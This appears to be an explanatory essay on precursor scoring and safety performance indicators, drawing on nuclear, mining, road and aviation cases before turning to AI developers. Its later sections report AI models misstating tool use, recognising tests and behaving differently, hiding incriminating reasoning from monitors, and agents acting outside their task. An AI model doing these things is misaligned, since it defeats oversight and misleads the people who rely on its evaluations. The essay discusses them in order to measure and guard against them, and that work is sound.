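A count of incidents gives each one the same weight, whether several barriers against a loss were still in place or only one. Engineers can instead estimate an event's *conditional loss probability*, the probability that a loss would have followed, given what had already gone wrong. A single event with a high conditional loss probability can justify action even when the number of incidents is still below the threshold for acting.

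### Scoring reactor events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored events at American reactors in this way for more than forty years. An expert committee recommended the idea in 1978, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. The loss event is core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and begins to melt.

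The NRC has a computer model of each plant's risks, built from event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each barrier according to whether it works. Each branch has a probability, and some paths end in core damage. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, and the model calculates the probability that enough of the other barriers would also have failed for core damage to occur.

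The analyst assigns barriers that worked their usual probability of failure, because setting it to zero would give every event that stopped short of core damage a score of zero.

Suppose a plant with two barriers against a core melt loses its outside electricity supply. Its diesel generators fail 1 time in 200, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without electricity fails 1 time in 50. If the core melts only when both fail, and the failures are independent, the power cut scores 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000. If the generators had failed and only the pump had saved the core, the event would score 1 in 50.

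A barrier can also be out of service while nothing else goes wrong. The NRC then estimates how many disturbances to expect while the barrier is out and multiplies this by the probability that the remaining barriers fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years on average, and a wiring fault disables its generators for three months. The expected number of power cuts in that time is 0.25/25, or 0.01. Each would have a 1 in 50 chance of causing core damage, instead of 1 in 10,000, so the fault adds 0.01 × (0.02 − 0.0001), or about 1 in 5,000, to the probability of core damage. If the fault had lasted one day, it would have added only about 1 in 460,000.

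The analyst therefore has to know when a fault began, which is often before anyone found it. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous one. If the plant's other generator was in maintenance for five days that month, the plant had no working generator for those days, although nobody knew it. Analysts search other reports from the same plant, up to a year back, for such overlaps.

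NRC sorts the scores into bands:

| Score of at least | NRC's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | Power cut at South Texas 1 in 2024: 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Windstorm at Duane Arnold in 2020: 8 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | Damaged reactor vessel lid and other faults at Davis-Besse in 2002: 6 in 1,000 |

The NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors has no entry later than Davis-Besse. The highest score on the list, 4 in 10, is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a cable tray, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems.

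Some plants have a higher lowest cut-off for events that begin with a disturbance, so that a routine shutdown does not count as a precursor. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in 2024 scored 6 in 1,000,000, more than the power cut at South Texas, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's cut-off was 18 in 1,000,000. The number of precursors is therefore an inconsistent measure for comparing plants.

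According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC dismissed 141 after a first screening and analysed the other 24, of which 9 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. The total of 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024 was the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

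On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts above 100 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the plant. Debris that the storm washed into the cooling water clogged a strainer and reduced the flow to one generator. Operators bypassed the strainer, and both generators kept running until the plant regained outside power about 25 hours later. NRC inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance.

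NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the probability of core damage from the event at 8 in 10,000. According to NRC's annual report for 2020, the event was the first since 2012 to score above 1 in 10,000. The plant had only two safety-grade generators and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from. On the most likely path to core damage, which made up about 35 per cent of that probability, both generators fail, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and operators do not restore power within 30 minutes.

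The score is high because so much depended on two generators, a design weakness that good work by the operators does not remove. An inspector looking only for mistakes would have found little to report.

### Drift without an accident

A system can also move closer to a loss without any single event standing out. Denney and Pai describe *practical drift*, in which operators relax a safeguard to improve service, see no harm, and then relax another. Their example of the self-taxiing aircraft shows how to measure such a change, although its figures are illustrative.

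The aircraft's neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The barrier that disengages the network worked in 24 of 32 tests. Denney and Pai describe their uncertainty about the barrier's reliability with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. With *a* successes and *b* failures, Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a+b). The tests give Beta(24, 8), so the estimated reliability is 24/32, or 0.75.

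To update the estimate, engineers add the new successes to *a* and the new failures to *b*. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the probability of seeing y successes and x failures is proportional to p^y × (1−p)^x. By Bayes' theorem, the updated density is proportional to their product, p^(a+y−1) × (1−p)^(b+x−1), so the updated distribution is Beta(a+y, b+x).

Once the operators delay the disengagement, the barrier fails in 4 of 10 taxi runs. The new distribution is Beta(30, 12), and the estimated reliability falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

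The barrier worked in only six of the ten new runs, but the estimate falls only slightly because the 32 earlier tests outweigh them. The operators had since changed when the barrier acts, so the earlier tests were of a different barrier, and engineers could justify giving them less weight. The new runs alone give an estimate of 0.6, but ten runs are too few for a precise figure.

The lower reliability raises the barrier's estimated probability of failure from 25 to 28.6 per cent, a factor of 1.14. Denney and Pai also reason that the runway markings must have been obscured in the four runs in which the barrier failed, so they raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210, a factor of 1.33. The probability of running off the side of the runway rises by a factor of 1.49, mostly because of the higher estimate for obscured markings. This is slightly less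 than the product of the two factors, 1.52, presumably because some of the risk comes from controller malfunctions, which did not change.

These two updates are hard to reconcile, because the first treats all ten runs as tests of the barrier, while the second assumes that the markings were obscured, and the barrier therefore needed, in only four. If the aircraft needed the barrier in all ten runs, the estimate for obscured markings should rise to 20 in 210, and the overall risk would roughly double. If the aircraft needed it in only four, the barrier failed all four times, and the risk would rise by a factor of about 1.7. Both increases are larger than the one Denney and Pai calculate.

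In the second step, the operators let aircraft stray further from the centreline and also delay the emergency braking. Denney and Pai put the reliability of the braking at about 0.96 but give no data for this figure. The probability of leaving the runway is then fifteen times the original estimate and ten times the estimate after the first change. If only the braking changed, its probability of failure must have risen from about 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent.

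Both barriers lost about 3.6 percentage points of reliability. This meant one-seventh more failures for the barrier that already failed a quarter of the time, but ten times as many for the braking, which had hardly ever failed. A company that tracks how often its barriers work could easily overlook the change in braking, so it should track how often they fail.

The example also does not meet its own safety target of one runway excursion per million taxi runs. Denney and Pai suppose that a tenth of all runs take place in the example's conditions, at dusk on a wet runway with poor visibility, and they set the limit for those runs at 1 in 100,000. That limit is generous because it gives one set of conditions the whole allowance for all runs. The original estimate of 1.6 in 100,000 is still above it, although Denney and Pai assume that the aircraft met its target at the start.

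The ratio of the new estimate to the old one is still useful. After the first change, the aircraft stayed in the "low" category on the paper's coarse risk scale, so a company that watched only the category would have missed a 49 per cent increase in the estimate. Denney and Pai suggest calculating the ratio repeatedly and fitting a trend line to it. A company could then apply ordinary alarm rules to the slope.

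### Conflicts between road users

Road engineers don't need an event tree to measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. *Time to collision* is the distance between the vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Where paths cross, researchers often use *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. They call an encounter a *traffic conflict* if the measure they use falls below a chosen limit.

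An older method assumed a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko replaced the ratio with extreme-value theory in a 2006 study of right-angle crashes at urban junctions. Their method needed no crash records. Jones and colleagues later applied extreme-value theory to rare answers from language models.

In one version, *peaks over threshold*, researchers select the conflicts and fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer as the time to collision approaches zero. A crash is a time to collision of zero or less, so they extend the curve to zero to estimate the probability of a crash. They then multiply by the number of conflicts and scale the result up to a year. Another version, *block maxima*, divides the observations into equal periods and uses only the closest encounter in each. According to *Advances and Applications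 of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), the data usually come from a few hours to a few days of video. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) instead applies peaks over threshold to simulated traffic, so its forecast also depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

Suppose a camera records 200 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in 100 hours. Of these, 100 are below 1.4 seconds and 50 are below 1.3, so the number halves with every tenth of a second. If this pattern continues to zero, the number halves 15 times, which gives 200/2¹⁵, or 0.006 crashes per 100 hours, about one crash every two years.

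Small errors in the curve have large effects on this forecast. If each halving took 0.12 seconds instead of 0.1, the forecast would be three crashes a year. Researchers usually fit a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the share of conflicts that come at least x seconds closer than the limit is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the steady halving in the example, with σ at 0.144 seconds. With the same σ, a ξ of 0.1 gives 14 crashes a year, and a ξ of −0.1 gives none at all. The standard error of ξ from 200 conflicts is about 0.07, so the data could not rule out either value.

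*Road safety of passing maneuvers* explains that the extrapolation also assumes the process behaves smoothly from the observed conflicts to a crash. This assumption may not hold, because drivers in most conflicts see the danger and brake, whereas a driver looking at a phone may crash without braking. If distracted drivers cause most of the crashes, the near misses of attentive drivers are a poor basis for estimating the number of crashes, even if near-crashes broadly track crashes. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) cautions that the probability of a conflict in its model is not the probability of a collision.

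Comparisons are probably more reliable than absolute forecasts, because some errors affect both sides of the comparison. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) compares post-encroachment times before and after a change to traffic signals that gives pedestrians a head start over turning cars. Its model allows for the possibility that one close encounter makes another more likely soon afterwards, because treating encounters as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

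### Objections to precursor scores

A precursor score depends on the model that produced it. NRC's staff changed their model of Duane Arnold in more than ten ways before scoring the storm. For example, they added the operators' ability to bypass a clogged strainer, and they tripled the failure rates of the plant's portable pumps and generators because such equipment had proved less reliable than permanent equipment. NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021) gives the score under other assumptions:

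| Assumption | Score per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Final analysis | 8 |
| No credit for portable equipment | 78 |
| Staff five times as likely to make errors with portable equipment | 19 |
| Staff one-fifth as likely to make those errors | 5.8 |
| Bypassing the strainer may have harmful effects | 15 |
| The plant must regain power within 72 hours | 11 |

Four of the five alternatives would make the storm a significant precursor. NRC's preliminary score was 1 in 1,000, which is the cut-off. After comments from the plant's operator and an industry group, NRC accepted that the plant could have regained outside power within 24 hours and lowered the score to 8 in 10,000.

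The change may well have been right, but operators have more reason to point out an overlooked safeguard than an overlooked danger. NRC therefore credits an extra safeguard only if it was in place at the time, and asks for evidence such as written procedures and staff training. It also publishes its assumptions, so others can repeat the calculation. The ranking of events is more reliable than the exact scores. Even the lowest score for Duane Arnold is over a hundred times that of the 2024 power cut at South Texas.

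Another objection is that a model covers only the accident paths its builders included. In 2024, most of NRC's plant models still did not include fires or floods inside the plant, despite the Browns Ferry fire. NRC had not added earthquakes to all of them until 2017, or high winds until 2020. If an analyst scores a broken pump with a model that has no fires, the score is too low because it omits the chance that a fire disables the other pumps.

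The NRC's analysts try to correct for this by consulting the plant's own fire studies and judging whether fires would raise the event's score above the cut-off. This works for known hazards, but not for an accident path nobody has imagined. The event reports also have gaps, because plants usually don't have to report the failure of one unit when others can do the same job. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

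Adding up the scores to estimate how often accidents happen also overstates the risk. Suppose plants like the one with two barriers have 10,000 power cuts. The generators fail in 50 of them, and in one of those the pump fails too and the core melts. The 9,950 power cuts in which the generators worked score 1 in 10,000 each, for a total of about 1. The 49 in which only the pump saved the core score 1 in 50 each, also for a total of about 1. The near misses add up to about 2, although there was only one accident, because the sum includes the same path to a core melt twice, once from the power cut and again from the generator failure.

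In this example, scoring the path at only one stage fixes the problem. Fifty generator failures, each scored at 1 in 50, give the correct total of 1. Real plants have many overlapping paths. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three more careful estimators on events from 1990 to 1993.

Double counting can also occur within one score. NRC's model assumes that a diesel generator spends 1.48 per cent of its time in maintenance, or about 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 of those hours, the model already includes the overlap. Analysts enter the maintenance separately only when it lasted longer than the model assumes, and they then remove the built-in maintenance time.

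NRC still adds up the scores, but it uses the total as an index of how risk changes over time. Overcounting matters less for that purpose if it stays roughly constant. The bigger problem is that a few events dominate the index. In NRC's figures for 2015 to 2024, two of the 74 precursors, one of them Duane Arnold, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

The NRC found no statistically significant increase in any category of precursor over the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. With so few events, though, the test could easily miss a real increase. Precursors involving diesel generator failures totalled 16 in the last three years, which tied the highest three-year total in the programme's history, yet the ten-year trend for such failures was not significant.

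### What is missing for AI systems

There are no agreed event trees for AI agents. The NRC scores every reactor event against the same loss, core damage, using a model of the plant and failure rates from decades of operation. An AI developer faces many losses, from a deleted database to a break-in at another company, and may replace its AI model within months, before it has learned how often the safeguards around that model fail.

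A developer can still score events for one well-defined loss. The hypothetical coding agent causes a loss when it changes something outside its task. By the company's own limits, 1 session in 100 has overly wide write access, and about 6 per cent of attempts get past the monitor and the halting system. An attempt that the permissions blocked therefore scores 0.01 × 0.06, or 6 in 10,000. An attempt in a session with overly wide access scores 6 in 100, even if the company halted it in time. The company should investigate the second event far more urgently, although each counts as one attempt.

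These scores depend on the assumption that wide access and attempts are independent. If half of all attempts happen in sessions with wide access, the blocked attempt's score rises fiftyfold, to 3 in 100. A reactor has a similar problem when one storm threatens both generators. But an agent, unlike a broken generator, may respond to one barrier by looking for a way around the next. The developer would have to measure how often the monitor catches an agent that has already got past the permissions, which may be much less often than it catches ordinary attempts.

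Denney and Pai can draw an event tree for their aircraft, even though it includes a neural network, because the network has a single job and a short list of ways to fail. A general-purpose agent has no such list. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model included instructions to ignore developer messages in summaries of its own work. It is unclear what else would have had to go wrong before someone came to harm. One analyst could reasonably put the chance of harm from that incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and they would have no shared model to settle the disagreement.

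Until there is one, developers could report which barriers failed in each serious incident, which held, and how often those that held had worked in tests. This would distinguish an incident that the first of four barriers stopped from one that reached the last, though it would not give a probability.

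## Whether precursors predict losses

Precursors give useful warning only if systems that have more of them later have more losses. Researchers have tested this with records from thousands of mines and with cameras in ordinary cars. There is much less evidence for aviation indicators, and AI developers have only begun to compare their forecasts with what happens after release.

### The accident triangle

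In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers drew the numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor incidents would reduce deaths in the same proportion.

Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio of minor to serious injuries. The ratio also varies with the type of work. In confined spaces there are only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. But minor incidents could still predict deaths without a fixed ratio, if workplaces with more minor incidents later have more deaths.

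Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, tested this on 27,466 US mines, using records from 2000 to 2012 that include 772 deaths. They calculated how each additional incident at a mine in one year changed its chance of a fatal accident in the next:

| One more of these in a year | Chance of a fatal accident the next year | The same, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |
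| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

The two columns differ so much because a mine with ten times the working hours will have roughly ten times the near misses and deaths, even if an hour's work there is no more dangerous. The first column helps a company guess which of its mines will have the next death. The second, which allows for hours, is closer to showing whether a mine is more dangerous than others of its size. Moore and colleagues treat the two as upper and lower bounds, because allowing for hours can also hide part of a real effect.

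One estimate is that about 83 near misses raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. That figure seems too high, because effects in this kind of model multiply. Each near miss multiplies the risk by 1.08, so 25 are enough to match one disabling injury.

The best predictor was the total number of days that injured workers lost or spent on restricted duty. Allowing for hours worked, a mine with more than 100 such days was 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as a mine with none. If a mine with none had a 1 in 500 chance, a mine with more than 100 would have about a 1 in 186 chance. That is a good reason to inspect the mine, though about 185 out of 186 such mines would have no fatal accident that year.

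The records also provide little information about timing. Yorio and Moore (2018) tried intervals shorter than a year in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* and found no effect, because so many monthly counts were zero.

### Minor and severe accidents with different causes

Critics of the triangle object that minor and severe accidents often have different causes, so preventing one kind may do little to prevent the other. The mining records partly support them. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29 per cent of deaths but only 10 per cent of injuries with lost or restricted days and 6 per cent of milder ones. Handling materials caused about a third of each group of injuries but is not among the ten leading causes of death. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* reports a similar difference for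 transport, which was involved in 40 per cent of deaths, 9 per cent of injuries that caused temporary disability and 5 per cent of those that caused none.

In the mining records, 73 per cent of near misses were roof falls and only 0.4 per cent involved powered haulage, the leading cause of death. This probably reflects the reporting rules more than the dangers. Mines must report every unplanned roof fall, but Yorio and Moore's list of reportable events does not include a truck nearly running someone over. A mine could therefore cut its near-miss count by almost three-quarters by preventing roof falls, without making haulage any safer.

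Other research is divided. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found that accidents of different severity have different causes and another that found they have the same causes. National figures are also ambiguous. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the US rate of recordable injuries fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 hours between 1993 and 2016, yet deaths in 2016 reached an eight-year high of 5,190. But the deaths are a count, not a rate, and can rise simply because more people are working. The same pattern would appear if companies stopped reporting minor injuries.

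The Campbell Institute, a US workplace-safety organisation, wants companies to concentrate on minor incidents that could have killed someone. A five-metre fall that only bruises a worker would count, but a paper cut would not. This seems the right lesson from the mining data, because an incident is worth counting as a precursor if it could have led to the loss, however little harm it did.

### Near-crashes and crashes

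Road researchers can compare near misses with accidents more directly through naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors fitted to ordinary people's cars to record everyday driving. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed a study of 100 cars that recorded about 70 crashes and 760 near-crashes.

The researchers found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes, and no evidence that their causes differed. Estimates based on near-crashes tended to understate how much a risk factor raises the chance of a crash, but they were more precise because there were many more near-crashes. The random error in a count of 70 is about 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a count of 760.

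The understatement may arise because distracted drivers often crash without braking, so fewer of their dangerous moments end as near-crashes. Most of the crashes in the study were minor, so the result supports using near-crashes to study ordinary collisions more than to predict deaths.

### Aviation's untested metrics

Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues (2019), in *How does aviation industry measure safety performance?*, reviewed research and industry practice and found little empirical evidence connecting indirect measures of safety with accidents. Organisations had developed many metrics for their safety processes without thoroughly testing them. For example, most safety culture questionnaires lack outside validation, and researchers disagree about whether a good safety culture produces good safety management or results from it.

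Accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether an indicator predicts them. Kaspers and colleagues put the rate at about three per million departures. An airline with 100,000 departures a year would therefore expect about one accident every three years, and would need decades of records to learn whether accidents follow bad readings. Refineries have the same problem with explosions.

A company can test an indicator sooner by checking whether it predicts events that are more common than major losses. A refinery, for example, could check whether units with more overdue repairs later have more leaks. If they do, the company would still need evidence from the whole industry that leaks precede explosions. The test is useful even so, because if overdue repairs do not predict leaks, they are unlikely to predict explosions caused by leaks.

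### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

Developers of language models can test predictions much faster, since a popular model gives millions of replies a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The developer takes real conversations with the previous model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then counts the replies that show each kind of unwanted behaviour. After release, the developer checks the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Most of the behaviour counted consists of incidents rather than losses, so the method tests whether a developer can predict the lower levels of a safety case.

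Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast 20 kinds of behaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They registered their first forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Here are three forecasts that did well and three that did badly, as rates per 100,000 replies:

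| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
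| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest of the 20 errors. A developer who relied on it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and earlier models. Successive models often behave alike, so a developer could also predict well by assuming that nothing will change. The simulation predicted better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but did no better on the overall score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance.

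The simulation did better for the behaviours that changed most. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much, so developers cannot choose to trust the simulation only for those.

The simulation also predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 large changes in rates of disallowed content across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and the difficult prompts 7. Difficult prompts are useful for finding possible failures but poor for estimating how often they will occur.

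To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time on its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More realism does not improve every forecast. At release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* gave a figure for harassment that amounts to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, which was closer to the observed rate of 63.4 than the later forecast of 36.5.

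Changing the simulation also makes old forecasts hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly test its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. The card gives a median error of 1.2, but that figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations after release, so it measures the realism of the simulation and leaves out any error from changes in how people use a new model. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of the method and running it again after release.

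OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure might be far rarer than that. Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots, because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the agent's tools and gave it copies of the original code. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

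Even realistic tests of familiar tasks may not cover what a more capable agent does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing evaluations missed new kinds of failure in a model built to work alone for long periods. It also reports that new evaluations based on those failures helped make the model safer.

### Testing a set of SPIs in use

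A developer who relies on SPIs is making an argument that can be wrong. Ratiu and colleagues write out this argument. Its top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid for the whole life of the vehicle. The supporting claims are that engineers define enough SPIs, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond effectively.

They then list 11 challenges. The most basic is that there may be no set of SPIs that can cover a complex vehicle in an open world. Another is that nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators will predict losses. Even if they do, engineers may not find the cause in time, or their response may fail.

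To find out whether any of this is happening, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs. These are six of them:

| The alarm is raised when | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs and no lower-level SPI had been violated | The SPIs gave no warning |
| An SPI is violated again before engineers have analysed the last violation | The team cannot keep up |
| Engineers cannot find the cause of a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
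| The same SPI is violated again after a fix | The fix did not work |
| High-level violations still come as a surprise after engineers update the SPIs | The new SPIs predict no better |
| Violations continue after the company restricts operation | The company needs tighter limits, or must ground the fleet |

The first alarm matters most because it tests whether the indicators give early warning of losses. It comes too late to prevent one loss, but it can reveal a gap before the next. Ratiu and colleagues proposed the meta-SPIs in 2024 and left trying them on a real system to future work.

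A loss can occur without an earlier violation of a safety performance indicator (SPI) even when no SPI is missing. Suppose the safety case allows a car to detect 1 pedestrian in 10,000 late, and one of those late detections ends in a collision. No lower-level SPI was violated, but the engineers had measured and accepted this path to the loss. If instead the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van and no SPI covered hidden pedestrians, the set of SPIs would have a gap. Engineers therefore have to trace the path to each loss before they add an indicator.

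If some safety performance indicator (SPI) is always in violation, every loss will appear to have had a warning, even if the indicators don't predict losses. To judge an indicator, a company needs to know how often losses follow its violations and how often they happen without one.

Suppose a robotaxi company operates in 20 cities for a year, which gives 240 city-months. In 24 of them, the previous month's braking SPI was in violation. The company has 12 serious incidents, each in a different city-month, and 6 of them fall in those 24. The chance of an incident was therefore 25 per cent after a violation and 2.8 per cent otherwise. If violations were unrelated to incidents, about one of the 12 would be expected to follow a violation, and the chance of six or more would be below 1 in 1,000. The SPI has predictive value, although half the incidents did not follow a violation and three-quarters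 of the violations were not followed by an incident the next month. As with the mines, the company should check that a few busy cities with more violations and more incidents don't account for the result.

Preventing crashes makes this test harder. If engineers prevent them by repairing the brakes after every violation, the records will show violations without crashes, and the indicator will look useless. The company can get a fairer result from data recorded before anyone acted on the SPI. It can also look at what engineers found when they investigated violations, since worn brakes are evidence that the warning was right even if nobody crashed.

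### When an indicator becomes a target

People who are judged by an indicator have a reason to improve the number without improving safety, and the easiest way is to report less. Suppose a factory has 50 injuries in a year and workers report 45 of them. The next year, managers' bonuses depend on the injury count, and workers report 35. Reported injuries have fallen by 22 per cent, but if workers now report only half of their injuries, the true number has risen from 50 to 70.

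Deaths and permanent disabilities are much harder to conceal than near misses, so under-reporting is a likely explanation when reports of minor incidents fall sharply but severe injuries do not. A better check is to compare the company's figures with records that don't affect bonuses, such as those of the clinic that treats its workers.

The number of near-miss reports is an especially poor performance target. It may rise because the work has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report. Rewarding a low count will discourage reporting, and demanding ten reports a month will produce trivial ones. It is safer to use the reports to find hazards and to judge performance by a measure that does not depend on voluntary reporting.

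Choosing the best result from several tests has a similar effect. The safety case for the hypothetical coding agent requires its monitor to detect at least 95 per cent of planted attempts to make changes outside a task. A monitor with a true detection rate of 90 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of passing a test with 100 planted attempts. If the company runs the test five times and reports the best result, the chance rises to 26 per cent.

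Tests of AI models' abilities can have a similar problem. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra stated that each score was the maximum at any level of effort, meaning how long the model thinks. Someone who uses the model at one setting may therefore not get the best result on every test. The system card for GPT-5.6 had instead shown how performance changed across levels of effort, which is harder to misread. For an SPI, the company should fix the settings, the number of runs and the scoring method before it sees any results, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts.

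An AI model can itself distort an indicator if it recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort sessions into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of sessions from each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

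Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem, and measuring behaviour in real use reduces it further.

Measurements in real use can still mislead if they depend on what the model writes while it reasons. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being evaluated fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per 100,000 replies. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or only mentioned its suspicion less often. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. An SPI that counts suspicious reasoning could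 therefore improve while behaviour stays the same or gets worse. A developer can guard against this by also counting the model's actions, such as file changes, and investigating whenever the two counts diverge.

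## Acting on a violated indicator

To prevent a loss after an SPI is violated, the company has to detect the violation, work out what it means and change how the system operates. Together these steps must take less than the lead time, the time between the first usable warning and the loss event.

### Time budgets for cars and agents

A fleet of cars has no fixed lead time, because the next trip could end in a crash. Engineers can still calculate the chance of a loss before a fault is repaired. Suppose a robotaxi company allows one serious incident per 100 million kilometres, and a software update makes its cars ten times as dangerous. If the fleet drives 1.6 million kilometres a month, the company should expect a serious incident about every six months. If it takes a month to find and repair the fault, the chance of an incident in that time is 15 per cent. With a fleet ten times as large,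 the chance would be 80 per cent, and the company would have to find and repair the fault in three days to reduce it to 15 per cent. Ratiu and colleagues make the general point that the time available for a response depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen.

The hypothetical coding agent could delete a database in seconds. Its company holds every change for 10 seconds before carrying it out. If the monitor takes 4 seconds to flag a change, 6 seconds remain to halt the session, which is too little time for a person to read it. A program therefore has to halt the session, and people decide afterwards whether it may continue. The car company's engineers, by contrast, can often investigate before they act.

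A company can also take temporary precautions while engineers look for the fault. The car company can lower the fleet's speed. The agent's company can hold each change for longer, but a session that makes 50 changes one after another already spends 8 minutes waiting. A 40-second hold would raise that to 33 minutes, so the company might use it only for deletions.

### Who may order what

Responses to a violation range from closer watching to a full stop. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues mention lower speeds, keeping the fleet out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding it. Here is how a company might assign the decisions:

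| Response | Robotaxi fleet | Coding agent | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Review more clips | Read more unflagged sessions | Any safety engineer |
| Restricted operation | Lower speed, or avoid some streets | A person approves every change | Engineer on duty |
| Rollback | Return to the previous software | Return to the previous model | Engineer on duty |
| Full stop | Ground the fleet | Halt all sessions | Engineer on duty |
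| Restart after a full stop | | | Senior safety committee |

A fairly junior person can stop everything here, because finding a director at night would use up the time available to respond. Only a senior committee can approve a restart, which can usually wait until the committee has seen the evidence.

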